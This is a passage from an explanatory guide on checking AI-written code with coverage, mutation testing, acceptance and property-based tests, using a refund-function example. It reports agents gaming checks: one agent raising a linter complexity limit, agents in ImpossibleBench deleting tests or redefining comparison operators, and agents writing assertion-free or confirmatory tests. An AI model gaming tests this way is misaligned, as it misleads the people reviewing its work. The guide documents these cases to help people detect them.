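Differences between machines can change a result too. *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (2026) reports runs of 116 projects with different operating systems, browsers and versions of Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The results of 28 tests depended on these choices, and 39 projects had similar trouble in their set-up or packages. Memory limits matter as well. In the tests of agents on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 reported in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure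 noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), infrastructure errors affected 5.8 percent of tasks when the system stopped any container that exceeded its specified resources, and 0.5 percent when there was no cap.

A clean environment can also make working code fail if it lacks packages the code needs. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reran patches that the benchmark SWE-bench Pro had accepted, using containers without internet access that held only the packages required by the reference solution. In a small sample of tasks where the researchers expected trouble, 6 of 15 patches failed every run. All six passed once the containers included the packages those patches used.

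Verdicts are much steadier when the environment is well controlled. In a separate experiment, Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 archived evaluations of agents' patches six times each, with very little processing power in half of the runs. Only 23 verdicts, or 1.2 percent, differed from the archive in all six runs, and seven of those matched it on a second machine.

Their offline experiment also included a control worth copying. Before judging any patch, they checked that the reference solution passed and the unchanged code failed in the same environment. A checker without a reference solution can run the tests on the code as it was before the agent's change. If tests that used to pass now fail on that version too, the environment is the more likely cause.

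### What static analysis detects

Static analysis examines code without running it, so it needs neither test inputs nor expected results. Four kinds of tool are common:

| Tool | What it detects | An example in refund code |
|---|---|---|
| Type checker | Values of the wrong kind | A call that passes the text "900" where the function declares a number |
| Linter | Likely mistakes, poor style and excessive size | A variable that nothing uses |
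| Security scanner | Patterns that attackers can exploit, and passwords left in files | A database query that includes a customer's input unchecked |
| Dependency rules | Forbidden connections between parts of a program | Refund code that imports code from the web pages |

None of them finds the refund defect. Both `amount > 500` and `amount >= 500` compare two numbers and give true or false, so a type checker accepts either. A linter may recommend naming the number, but `amount > APPROVAL_LIMIT` would be wrong in the same way. The code is wrong only because the requirement includes the words "or more", and these tools don't check the code against the requirement. A clean result means that the code broke none of the enabled rules.

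### Böckeler's experience with limits and rules

In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, Böckeler describes how agents responded to such tools while rebuilding her dashboard. She gave them almost no written guidance on code quality because she wanted to see how well they would do by relying on the tools' feedback.

She got the easiest gains from limits on arguments per function, file length, function length, and cyclomatic complexity. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, and rises with each condition. Her linter, ESLint, enforces none of these limits by default, so she had to set them herself.

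She also rewrote some of the linter's messages to include instructions for the agent. In the message about `any`, a label that turns off type checking for a value in the language TypeScript, she asked the agent to judge whether a proper type was worth adding and, if not, to suppress the warning and give a reason. If code exceeded a size or complexity limit and the agent found no good way to restructure it, it could raise the limit slightly. The rule would then apply again if the code got worse.

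The agent often raised the complexity limit, though it suggested good improvements when she pressed it. It didn't loosen any other rule, and she later discovered that this was the only limit she hadn't written instructions for. That suggests the instructions make a difference, although this is one developer's observation on one application.

Böckeler found that the suppressed warnings and raised limits were a good place to start her own review. Anyone who receives code from an agent can do the same by searching the diff for comments such as `eslint-disable` and for changes to the linter's settings. The linter may report no warnings only because the agent turned some of them off.

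Rules can also work against each other. The limits on file and function length led to useful restructuring, but they also led the agent to split the web pages into smaller and smaller components, which then had to pass long lists of values to one another. Each new set of rules flagged both real and irrelevant problems. Böckeler worries that too much feedback could lead an agent to restructure code needlessly.

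Her dependency rules worked well. One rule prohibited code that fetched data from outside services from importing code from the layer above it. The agent broke the rules a few times and then corrected itself. But rules like these can refer only to imports, file names and folders. When she changed how users choose a date range, the agent had to edit more than 40 files. An AI review later traced this to pages that passed the same few values separately at every level, which no rule about imports prohibits.

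### Statement and branch coverage

Coverage tools record which parts of a program run during the tests. The two most common measures are:

statement coverage = statements that ran at least once ÷ all executable statements

branch coverage = branches taken at least once ÷ all branches

An `if` has two branches, one for when its condition is true and one for when it is false. The refund function has two branches and three statements (the `if` and the two `return` lines), not counting the line that names the function.

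The agent's original tests cover all of these. To see how the figures arise, suppose it had written only two tests, one for 100 dollars without approval and one for 600 dollars with approval:

```python
def test_small_refund():
    assert process_refund(100, False) == "paid"

def test_approved_refund():
    assert process_refund(600, True) == "paid"
```

The condition is false in both, so both run only the `if` and `return "paid"`. Statement coverage is 2/3, or 67 percent, and branch coverage is 1/2, or 50 percent. The coverage report would list `return "held"` as a line that never ran, which is useful because no test checks whether the function can hold a refund.

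Now suppose the agent adds a third test to fill the gap:

```python
def test_large_refund():
    process_refund(600, False)
```

This call runs the missing line and takes the missing branch, so both measures rise to 100 percent. But the test contains no assertion, a statement that compares the result with the expected one. It would pass whether the function returned "paid", "held" or nothing, and fail only if the function crashed.

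The defect at 500 dollars is still there, and the coverage figures don't reveal it. A refund of 500 dollars takes the same branch as one of 100, so adding a test for it would leave both coverage figures unchanged. Multiple condition coverage is a stricter measure that requires a test for every combination of the individual conditions, or 2ⁿ tests for a decision with n conditions. The refund function has two conditions, so it needs four tests. Testing amounts of 100 and 600 dollars, each with and without approval, satisfies this measure but still misses the defect at 500.

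Coverage also doesn't measure missing code. If the agent had forgotten the approval rule and written a function containing only `return "paid"`, one test would bring statement coverage to 100 percent.

### Coverage and the ability to find faults

The best-known study of the value of test coverage is *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, by Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014). They created 31,000 test suites by randomly selecting from the developer-written tests of five large Java programs. For each suite, they measured coverage and the share of small, deliberately introduced faults that it detected.

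Suites with higher coverage usually detected more faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites with the same number of tests, the correlation weakened, typically to low or moderate. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 when they counted faults across the whole program. The stricter kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than statement coverage.

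They advised developers to use coverage to find under-tested code and not to set it as a target. Their evidence has limits, since artificial faults stood in for real ones and few of the suites reached very high coverage. It also concerns tests written by people. For AI-written tests, coverage is an unreliable guide when the code the model sees may already be faulty, as Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) found in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*

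One file in Böckeler's dashboard had 100 percent statement coverage but no unit tests (tests of one small piece of code by itself), because a test of the whole application happened to run every line. When a tool made small changes to the file, 13 of them caused no test to fail.

### Tests that assert little or confirm what the code does

Agents often write tests like the third refund test. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) classified 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests from five coding agents. Of these changes, 80.2 percent contained no assertions or only weak ones, such as a check that a value exists. An assertion counted as strong if, for example, it compared a value with an expected one or checked for a particular error.

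That figure overstates the problem, because a change to an existing file may leave strong assertions elsewhere in the file untouched. The share of new files with strong assertions is a fairer measure, and it ranged from 18 percent for OpenAI Codex to 67 percent for Claude Code. The agents were active between December 2024 and July 2025, so current ones may do better.

Jhanglani and colleagues reach a more favourable result from the same collection of pull requests, rating 85 percent of agents' assertions as strong, against 88 percent of people's. The two findings are compatible, because a file without assertions doesn't lower the share of assertions that are strong. But the comparison with people is shaky, since their tool couldn't recognise a common Python style of assertion.

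The same study found that agents used zero as a test input more than twice as often as people did, and tried empty values more often. This is a strength, but it wouldn't help with the refund function, because 500 is an edge case only under the shop's rule, not a standard one for almost any program like zero or an empty value.

Even a strong assertion may check nothing useful. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a task in which the agent writes tests for a function that processes incoming email. GPT-5.4 tested a case in which the program had already seen all the messages, asserting that the function returned 0, that a certain call never happened and that there were still two messages. When the benchmark replaced the whole function with `return 0`, the test still passed, because doing nothing satisfied all three assertions.

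An agent can also choose test cases that fit its own mistake, which *VerifierBench* (2026) calls "confirmatory self-testing". The study asked agents to write programs that judge other programs' solutions, and some of these judges imposed conditions that weren't in the task. For eight of the 16 such judges that the study examined, the agent had tested its judge only on solutions that met the extra condition. In another case, a judge mishandled solutions that left out an optional setting. The agent's tests didn't reveal this because every sound solution among them included the setting. The refund agent's tests at 100 and 900 dollars miss its mistake in the same way.

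Banik and colleagues recommend checking every new test file with a simple rule that flags tests without assertions. In the refund example, the rule would flag the third test, and the agent could change the call to `assert process_refund(600, False) == "held"`. The suite would then have full coverage and an assertion in every test, but still no test of a 500-dollar refund. Coverage is useful for finding code that the tests don't run, but full coverage shows only that the code ran.

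## Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether a program's tests detect changes to its code. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. If a changed copy, called a mutant, passes all the tests, no test checks the behaviour that the change affected.

### The procedure

1. Run the tests on the unchanged program. They all have to pass, because a test that already fails can't show whether a mutant made a difference.
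2. Make the mutants, with one change in each.
3. Run the tests on each mutant.
4. Record the result. A test that fails kills the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant survives.
5. Set aside equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original program, so no test could kill them.
6. Compute the score.
7. Read the surviving mutants and decide what to do about each.

The score is the share of the remaining mutants that the tests killed:

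mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The changes in step 2 follow fixed rules called mutation operators. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes the five that Google uses. Three of them replace an arithmetic operator (`+` with `-`), a logical connector (`and` with `or`) or a comparison (`>` with `>=`). The fourth inserts an operator such as `not` before a value, and the fifth deletes a statement.

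Free tools automate most of mutation testing. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, recommends mutmut or cosmic-ray for Python, cargo-mutants for Rust and Stryker for JavaScript and TypeScript. If a person or an agent makes the changes instead, each mutant should have its own copy of the project. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) warns that mutants can interfere with one another when an agent tests several at once on the same branch.

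### Six mutants of the refund function

The coverage example ended with three tests. Two check that an unapproved refund of 100 dollars and an approved refund of 600 dollars go out, and the third tries an unapproved refund of 600 dollars but asserts nothing. The table shows how six mutants fare against these tests and then against two improved versions of the suite:

| Change to the function | Three tests as written | Third test asserts "held" | Tests added at 501 and 500 |
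|---|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `>=` | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| `500` becomes `501` | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| `and` becomes `or` | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| `not` disappears | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| `"held"` becomes `"paid"` | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| `"paid"` becomes `"held"` | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| Mutation score | 3/6 | 4/6 | 6/6 |

With `or`, the function holds the unapproved refund of 100 dollars, so the first test fails. Without `not`, it holds the approved refund of 600 dollars, so the second fails. Both tests fail when the last line returns "held". The other three mutants survive. One of them pays out large unapproved refunds, and the third test still passes because it doesn't check the result. If that test asserts "held", the mutant is killed and the score rises to 4/6. The agent's original tests, at 100 and 900 dollars, would have reached the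 same score.

To kill the remaining two, an agent would look for inputs where the mutant and the original give different results, and record what the original returns:

```python
def test_just_over_limit():
    assert process_refund(501, False) == "held"

def test_at_limit():
    assert process_refund(500, False) == "paid"
```

The score is now 6/6, and the function is still wrong. The last test has written the defect into the suite.

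The mutant with `>=` is the correct function. It differs from the original only for an unapproved refund of exactly 500 dollars, so its survival showed which input to check. Someone who had looked up that case in the requirement, instead of copying the expected result from the code, would have written "held" and seen the test fail. A person should therefore read the surviving mutants before an agent writes tests to kill them.

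*MuMuTestUp* (2026), a system in which AI agents update tests, divides surviving mutants into two groups by cause. If no test ran the changed line, the suite needs a test that does. If a test ran the line and the mutant still survived, the system requests stronger assertions. Stronger assertions would catch the mutant that pays out large refunds, but not the two at the limit. Tests ran that line too, but with refunds of 100 and 600 dollars, for which `>` and `>=` give the same result. The suite needs a test with a refund exactly at the limit to tell the two operators apart.

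### Equivalent mutants

Suppose the refund function began by treating negative amounts as zero:

```python
    if amount < 0:
        amount = 0
```

If a tool changes `<` to `<=` in code that replaces negative numbers with zero, the mutant also replaces zero with zero. It behaves exactly like the original, so no test can kill it. Counting it as a survivor would lower the score without revealing a gap in the tests.

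No program can recognise every equivalent mutant, because the problem is undecidable. People therefore often leave them in the count and accept a slightly low score. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) justifies this by calling the number of equivalent mutants negligible in practice. But *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad et al., 2026) cites a range of 5 to 20 percent, and *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper et al., 2025) gives 10 to 15 percent for rule-based tools. If 100 of 1,000 mutants are equivalent, a suite that kills all the others scores 90 percent.

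A score of 100 percent is therefore a poor target. *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (2025) notes that no threshold is universally accepted, though researchers typically treat a score above 80 percent as a sign of good tests.

An AI model can help to identify which surviving mutants are equivalent to the original code. Foster and colleagues gave a model the original and a mutant and asked whether the two always behave the same way. When the model answered yes, it was right 79 percent of the time, but it found only 47 percent of the equivalent mutants. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 95 and 96 percent, respectively.

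Some mutants aren't equivalent but still aren't worth writing a test for. In an example from Petrović and colleagues, a mutant reduces a list's initial capacity from 64 items to 16. A test could check the capacity, but it would fail whenever someone tuned that number, even though users would see no difference. Google's developers initially judged 85 percent of the mutants shown to them to be unproductive, meaning that the mutants were equivalent or that a test for them wouldn't improve the suite.

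### How AI-written tests score

The 13 changes that no test caught in Böckeler's dashboard were surviving mutants. They were in a file with 100 percent statement coverage and 75 percent branch coverage. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, Böckeler points out that a later change to one of the file's small functions could break a graph on the page. She concludes that mutation testing becomes crucial for anyone who leaves most of the testing to AI.

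Stryker writes its raw results to one huge file, which could have filled the agent's context window, so she generated a script that lets the agent query the file piece by piece. The script can list the files with the lowest scores, limit the list to changed files, and suggest whether each needs new tests or stronger assertions. The agent then wrote a prioritised plan for improving the tests.

*Improving AI-generated tests using mutation testing* describes a similar experience with a small web-monitoring tool. An AI model wrote the tests, another reviewed them twice, and coverage reached 98 percent. The programmer then had a model propose 40 realistic bugs and put them into the code one by one, and the tests caught 30 of them.

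People's tests also miss many mutants. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports mean mutation scores of 75 percent for Claude's tests, 65 percent for Cursor's and 55 percent for Codex's, against 57 percent for human-written ones. Claude took longer, though, averaging about 38 minutes to write 503 tests, while Codex wrote 58 in under three minutes. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (2026) used four methods to compare individual tests and also found Claude's no weaker than people's. It warns that a score of 90 percent for a whole suite doesn't identify the tests responsible for the weak 10 percent.

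Agents do much worse when they have to write tests from a specification. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), OpenAI's model Sol scored 25.5 percent with the benchmark's detailed specifications and 4 percent with the developers' own documentation, which is often brief and incomplete. It also wrote 40 percent fewer tests with the documentation. One mutant mishandled a case with two input files. Sol's suite missed it because every test used a single file, but Claude Opus killed it with a two-file test. Opus also made its own mutants more often than any other agent, without being told to.

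### The cost of running every mutant

A rough estimate of the running time is

total time = number of mutants × time for one run of the tests

Running a 30-second test suite on each of 1,000 mutants would take about 8.3 hours on one machine. The tool can stop testing a mutant as soon as one test fails, so the real time is usually shorter.

Mutating only the changed code and running only the tests that reach it shorten the run much further. If an agent changed a twentieth of the program, there would be about 50 mutants, and the run would take 25 minutes. If the tests that reach the changed lines take three seconds instead of 30, the run would take two and a half minutes. *TestJack* recommends mutating only the files that the model touched and, if the tests are still too slow, trying a sample of the mutants instead of skipping the check. Böckeler ran her mutation tests only on changed code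 and started each run by hand, because continuous runs would have taken too many resources.

Google has used both measures for years. When Petrović and colleagues described its system, Google had about two billion lines of code, too many to mutate in full. The system starts when a developer sends a change for review. It makes at most one mutant for each changed line that a test covers, skips lines such as logging statements, and runs only the tests that reach the mutated line. It then shows some of the surviving mutants as comments beside the code, with a limit of seven times the number of files in the change. Developers can mark a comment as not useful, and engineers use that feedback to write new rules about what to skip. Over six years, this raised the share of productive mutants from 15 to 89 percent.

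Google's system doesn't give developers a mutation score. Petrović and colleagues found that the score takes a lot of computation and is of little use to developers, who can't tell from a percentage what to do next. A surviving mutant shows a specific change that the tests would miss. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues later noted in *Please fix this mutant* (2023) that developers write more tests when they see such mutants. Someone checking an agent's work will likewise usually learn more from a few surviving mutants than from the score.

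### Mutants written by AI models

Rule-based tools produce many mutants that any test would catch. A language model can instead write a few that resemble the mistakes programmers make. In Wang and colleagues' study, for example, a model changed code to count a table's columns instead of its rows, which no standard mutation operator would do.

In September 2026, Kiele and colleagues compared the cost of mutation testing with a rule-based tool, mutmut, and with language models. They used 542 small Python problems from two benchmarks, each with a few basic tests and a much larger set of extended tests. The language models were given the problem, a correct solution and the basic tests, and had to write a bug that those tests would miss. A mutant counted as a verified fault if it passed the basic tests but failed at least one extended test, which meant it exposed a gap in the basic tests.

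| | Problem set | mutmut | GPT 5.1 Codex Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per mutant | HumanEval | 2.4 | 29.7 |
| Seconds per mutant | MBPP | 2.4 | 16.4 |
| Seconds per verified fault | HumanEval | 54.0 | 36.6 |
| Seconds per verified fault | MBPP | 41.9 | 22.5 |

The model took 7 to 12 times as long as mutmut per mutant but less time per useful mutant, because a far larger share of its mutants exposed a gap. Only about 5 percent of mutmut's mutants did. For the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 88 percent of mutants exposed a gap on HumanEval and 79 percent did on MBPP.

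The times don't account for the model's fees, and Kiele and colleagues still describe rule-based tools as the cheapest overall. The functions were also tiny. In a large project with slow tests, each useless mutant requires a full test run, which should favour the model, but the model would also have more code to read.

The models succeeded mostly because they were shown the tests. Without them, Gemini's success rate on HumanEval fell from 88 to 12 percent. Yet the programmer with the web-monitoring tool hid the tests from the model so that it wouldn't tailor its bugs to them. Both choices are reasonable for different purposes. A model that sees the tests is good at finding gaps in them, but its surviving bugs don't show how many ordinary bugs the suite would catch. To estimate that, the model should write its bugs without seeing the tests.

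Some surviving mutants in Kiele and colleagues' study revealed gaps in the task descriptions. One of the researchers read all 65 of the Gemini-written mutants that passed even the extended tests. Nine were equivalent, 49 were real faults that the tests had missed, and seven changed behaviour that the task had left open. For example, one task asked for a function to merge three dictionaries (lists of keys with their values) but didn't specify which value to keep when a key appeared more than once, so only the person who set the task could decide which behaviour was correct.

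Meta used model-written mutants for a narrower purpose, to prevent repeats of past privacy faults. Its system, ACH, gives a model a description of such a fault and asks for a similar one in another part of the code. If the existing tests miss the new fault, the model writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the mutant. Foster and colleagues ran the system on 10,795 classes (units of code) and obtained 571 tests. Engineers reviewed some of these tests and accepted 73 percent of them, but judged only 36 percent relevant to privacy. If Meta had kept only tests that raised line coverage, it would have discarded 277 of the 571. Those 277 tests run lines that existing tests already cover, but with new data, as a refund test at exactly 500 dollars would.

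Models also generate some useless mutants. A quarter of ACH's were trivially identical to the original code. Wang and colleagues reduced such problems by showing models real bugs from similar code and training them on mutants that behaved like real bugs. About 90 percent of their mutants compiled. For 93 percent of the real bugs, tests that had exposed the bug also detected its mutants, compared with 58 percent for an earlier method.

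### Whether mutation scores predict the detection of real bugs

Mutation testing is useful only if tests that catch artificial changes also catch real bugs. In SE Radio's *Goran Petrovic on Mutation Testing at Google* (2024), Petrović calls this the core assumption and says it holds, even though mutants may not look like real bugs. Research on human-written tests is less clear, and one well-known study found that the link between mutation score and detecting real bugs largely disappears when the test suites compared are the same size.

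In July 2026, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen repeated both that study and Inozemtseva and Holmes's study of coverage, using tests written by AI models. They took 318 functions from 17 Java projects in Defects4J, a collection that pairs real bugs with their corrections. They used eleven models, some both with and without reasoning, for a total of 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one test suite for the faulty version of every function and another for the corrected version. This produced 8,268 suites containing 101,123 tests. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the faulty one.

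They measured how closely the scores followed bug detection with the correlation r, which is 1 when two measures rise together in a straight line and 0 when there is no such relationship. For tests written from corrected code, the answer depended on what they compared:

- Between models, the average mutation score was a good guide, with r = 0.86. When every suite had the same number of tests (three, five or ten), r was between 0.70 and 0.83.
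- Between sets of suites written by the same model, the relationship was weak.
- When they pooled the suites of all models, the relationship was moderate at best.

A mutation score can therefore help someone choose a model to write tests, but it is little help in predicting which of two suites from the same model will catch more real bugs. Even for choosing a model, average branch coverage did just as well (r = 0.86 for both) and takes much less computation to measure.

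Some reports calculate the score from only the mutants on lines that the tests ran, and this version had no statistically significant relationship with bug detection between models. It can mislead, as the refund function shows. The first two tests alone never run `return "held"`, so they cover five mutants and kill three, which scores 60 percent. Adding the third test without an assertion brings the sixth mutant into the count, and the score drops to 50 percent, although the suite still kills the same three mutants.

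Models that wrote more tests didn't reliably kill more mutants or detect more bugs. The older studies built their larger suites by drawing more tests at random from a whole project, so those suites checked more of it. In this study, each suite covered one function, and its size depended partly on how much there was to test.

These results apply only when the model sees correct code. When Zhao and colleagues gave it the faulty version, coverage had only a weak relationship with bug detection in every comparison. A model that reads faulty code may take the fault for the intended behaviour. For example, one function was supposed to compare two pieces of text by their contents, however they were stored, but the faulty version reported a difference whenever the storage differed. A model wrote a test that "abc" equals "abc" stored in another way when it saw the correct version, but a test that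 they are not equal when it saw the faulty one. The 'not equal' test runs the right line with the right input, so it adds as much coverage as the correct test would.

Zhao and colleagues didn't compute mutation scores for tests written from faulty code, because mutation analysis requires tests that pass on the unchanged program. A test that exposes the bug fails on that program. For the refund function, the procedure would exclude a test that expects "held" at 500 dollars and accept one that expects "paid". A mutation score is therefore most informative after someone has established by other means that the code is right. It then indicates how well the tests will catch later mistakes.

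The between-model figures are based on only 13 data points, one for each setting. The models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, are from 2025, and each wrote its tests from a single prompt, without running them. Current agents, which run and revise their tests, may behave differently.

### Asking a model to kill the survivors

An AI model can write tests to kill the mutants that a suite leaves alive. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) measured how well this works, with the hypotheses and analysis plan made public before the paid runs. One model, the tester, writes a suite, and mutmut finds the surviving mutants. A second model, the critic, receives the exact code change in each survivor and writes tests to kill it. This repeats for up to four rounds, stopping early if two consecutive rounds kill no mutants. A new test counts only if it passes twice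 on the unchanged code, and mutmut, not a model, checks whether it kills a mutant.

In the first experiment, the tester was always Claude Sonnet 5, and the critic was either the same model or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The early analysis seemed to show that the OpenAI critic was far better. It killed 217 mutants that the Claude critic missed, and missed none that the Claude critic killed. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the two critics were equally good, was 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

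Almost all of that difference came from a fault in the software that called Claude, which cut off replies longer than 16,000 tokens without recording it. Claude's replies were long, so some of its test files arrived incomplete, and the software rejected them and credited no kills. OpenAI's critic wrote shorter replies and had no such limit. After Otterson corrected the fault and reran the affected cases where possible, the difference shrank to five mutants in one program, with a p-value of 0.0625, which didn't meet the plan's threshold of 0.05.

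No automatic safeguard had caught the fault, but an adversarial review of the finished analysis did, by examining why exactly those rounds kept failing. Otterson also found a crash that would have recorded every mutant as a survivor, and a setting that stopped the test runner from finding newly written tests. Otterson spent more on runs spoiled by such faults than on the runs that counted. Anyone who builds a mutation check can guard against some of these faults by first confirming that a test known to kill a particular mutant does so, as Otterson eventually did.

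A review by a different AI model pointed out another weakness in the first experiment. Each arm had started from its own test suite, and these suites varied a lot, so differences in the results might have come from the starting suites. In the second experiment, Otterson saved each starting suite and gave it to both critics. The experiment used four Python programs, with five starting suites for each.

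The Claude critic killed an average of 78 percent of the mutants that the starting suites had missed, with a 95 percent interval from 59 to 94 percent. Averages for individual programs ranged from 50 to 99 percent. The OpenAI critic did 18 percentage points better, with an interval from 4 to 35, but 39 of the 66 extra kills came from a single case. In that case, Claude's first reply had the wrong format and its second hit the token limit again, which was by then 32,000. This time the software detected and recorded the cut-off.

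Each additional mutant killed cost about 2.4 cents with Claude as the critic and 0.4 cents with the OpenAI model. Claude cost more mainly because it wrote nearly seven times as much. These figures are a rough guide at best, because they come from four programs, two of them Otterson's own.

Difficult mutants are easily mistaken for equivalent ones, as in the program with the 50 percent average. The OpenAI critic killed all ten of the program's surviving mutants in four of the five cases. The Claude critic killed exactly five every time, so its results alone might suggest that no test could kill the rest.

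None of this would have corrected the refund function. A critic that received the `>=` mutant could get credit only for a test that passes on the existing code, so it would have to assert that an unapproved refund of 500 dollars is "paid". If it read the requirement and asserted "held", the loop would discard the test. Otterson calls a discarded test of this kind a "wrong-oracle" test, and the first experiment removed 19 of them. The label is usually fair, but here the code would be at fault. Someone who uses a loop like this should also read the discarded tests, since any of those may have found a defect.

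### Tests that are meant to fail

Meta has since built a system that looks for this kind of test. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* that ACH now runs in the company's normal code checks, where it discards tests that fail on a proposed change. Two newer workflows, in use since September 2025, instead collect tests that pass on the previous version and fail on the new one.

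The simpler workflow treats the proposed change as a mutant of the old code and prompts a model to write tests that distinguish the new code from the old. The other prompts a model to identify what the change is meant to achieve and how implementing it could go wrong. It then makes a mutant of the old code for each risk, writes tests that kill those mutants, and runs the tests on the real change. This workflow found at least one failing test for 7.9 percent of changes, compared with 4 percent for the simpler one.

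A correct change can fail a test, because changes are often meant to alter behaviour. Meta's researchers therefore used rule-based checks and AI models to filter out likely false alarms, then sent engineers a short message asking whether the difference in behaviour was intended. Of 41 such messages, eight uncovered confirmed bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. Engineers reported that dismissing each of the others took only a few minutes.

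This works only when there is an earlier version to compare with. If the shop had older refund code that held refunds of exactly 500 dollars, a test of that amount would pass on the old code and fail on the agent's, and someone at the shop would have to decide which was right. But the refund function is new, so the shop has to get the expected result from the requirement.

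## Tests and proofs written from the requirement

Tests that an agent bases on its own code, or on its own reading of the task, can confirm its mistakes. A test that expects "paid" at 500 dollars would do this. Sion and April argue that having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the same misreading, which it may do by looking at the first agent's code, explanations or tests. It is safer to work out the expected results from the requirement before anyone looks at the code.

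### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test checks whether the work does what the person who asked for it wants. The writer needs to know how to call the program, but not how it works inside. One simple method is to find each limit in the requirement, choose values just below it, on it and just above it, and note the words that justify each expected result:

| Amount | Approved | Expected result | Reason |
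|---|---|---|---|
| 499.99 | No | "paid" | Below 500 dollars |
| 500 | No | "held" | "500 dollars or more" |
| 500.01 | No | "held" | "500 dollars or more" |
| 500 | Yes | "paid" | A manager has approved it |
| −20 | No | Unknown | The requirement doesn't cover negative amounts |

The refund function fails the second row. The requirement doesn't settle the last row, so the shop needs to decide it. Sion and April recommend recording such gaps as open questions for a person to answer.

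Broad requirements need to be split into narrower claims before anyone can test them. Sion and April give the example of a document service whose users may read only the documents they own. The tester splits this requirement into claims. One is that no request by one user returns another user's document, whether through a direct link, a list, a search or an export. Another is that a deleted document never comes back. Sion and April propose listing these claims, with the evidence each one needs, in a "Verification Contract" that a person approves before any code is written. The contract's length depends on the number of requirements and risks, so a person can still review it when the program is too long to read. This part of their proposal is untested, because their experiment gave the testers the specification itself.

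The tester then freezes the tests before reading the code. Reading it may suggest further tests, which the tester can add without changing the frozen ones. Tests written before the tester saw the code found most of the faults that Sion and April had planted in their test programs. Such tests can still be wrong, since the tester may misread the requirement too. When one fails, somebody should reread the requirement before blaming the code.

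### Held-out tests and who may edit them

An agent that can see the tests can fit its code to them, as the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests in SpecBench showed. The person who receives the work can therefore hide some acceptance tests from the agent. If a hidden test fails, Sion and April would give the agent the input, what the program did and the claim it violated, but not the test itself or a suggested fix.

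Suppose the shop reports that a refund of 500 dollars went out without approval, and the agent changes `amount > 500` to `amount > 499`. The function now holds that refund, but it also wrongly holds one of 499.99 dollars. The shop will discover this only if it reruns all the held-out tests, including those that passed before. Each failure the shop reports also reveals one of its hidden cases, so after several rounds the shop will need new ones.

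The coding agent shouldn't be able to edit the acceptance tests or their expected results. Sion and April cite ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task descriptions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. Some agents deleted tests, and others redefined the comparison operators the tests used. Sion and April also want the tester to leave repairs to the coding agent, because a tester who helps build the program has a stake in the result.

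Tests can be faulty, as the crashing harness in Sion and April's study was, so the agent needs a way to report a test that seems wrong and explain why. Whoever is responsible for the requirement then decides whether to change the test, and the version history records any change.

### Testing many inputs at once

Each acceptance test covers one case that somebody thought of. Four other methods let a computer produce the cases, and they differ mainly in how they judge the results:

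| Method | What goes in | What acts as the oracle | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based testing | Many generated inputs of a suitable kind | A rule that should hold for all of them | Inputs that the generator rarely produces, and behaviour the rule doesn't cover |
| Fuzzing | Random or altered inputs, often malformed | Crashes, memory errors, failed assertions and endless runs | Wrong answers from a program that keeps running |
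| Differential testing | The same inputs for two programs | The other program's output | Mistakes that both programs make |
| Metamorphic testing | Sets of related inputs | A known relation between the outputs | Mistakes that leave the relation intact |

### Property-based testing

For the refund function, one property is that it holds every unapproved refund of 500 dollars or more. This code tries it on 100 random amounts:

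```python
import random

for _ in range(100):
    amount = random.randint(1, 10_000)
    if amount >= 500:
        assert process_refund(amount, False) == "held"
```

The property is false for only one of the 10,000 possible amounts, which is 500. The chance that 100 draws include it is

1 − (9,999/10,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 percent

The test will therefore pass about 99 times in 100. The shop would need about 30,000 draws for a 95 percent chance of finding the defect. Drawing only from 500 to 10,000 hardly helps, because that range still contains 9,501 amounts.

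A better generator picks values near boundaries more often. If it picks 499, 500 or 501 half the time and any amount the other half, the chance of missing 500 in 100 draws is less than one in 80 million. Property-testing libraries such as Hypothesis, for Python, give extra weight to the ends of a range. This helps if the tester has set the range to start at 500, a number the tester has to take from the requirement. In this example the computer could also try all 10,000 amounts in a fraction of a second, but a program with several inputs soon has too many combinations to try them all.

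A function that held every refund would also satisfy the property, so the shop needs a second property, that the function pays every refund that is under 500 dollars or has approval. Together the two properties cover the whole rule, but complete coverage is rarely possible for a larger program.

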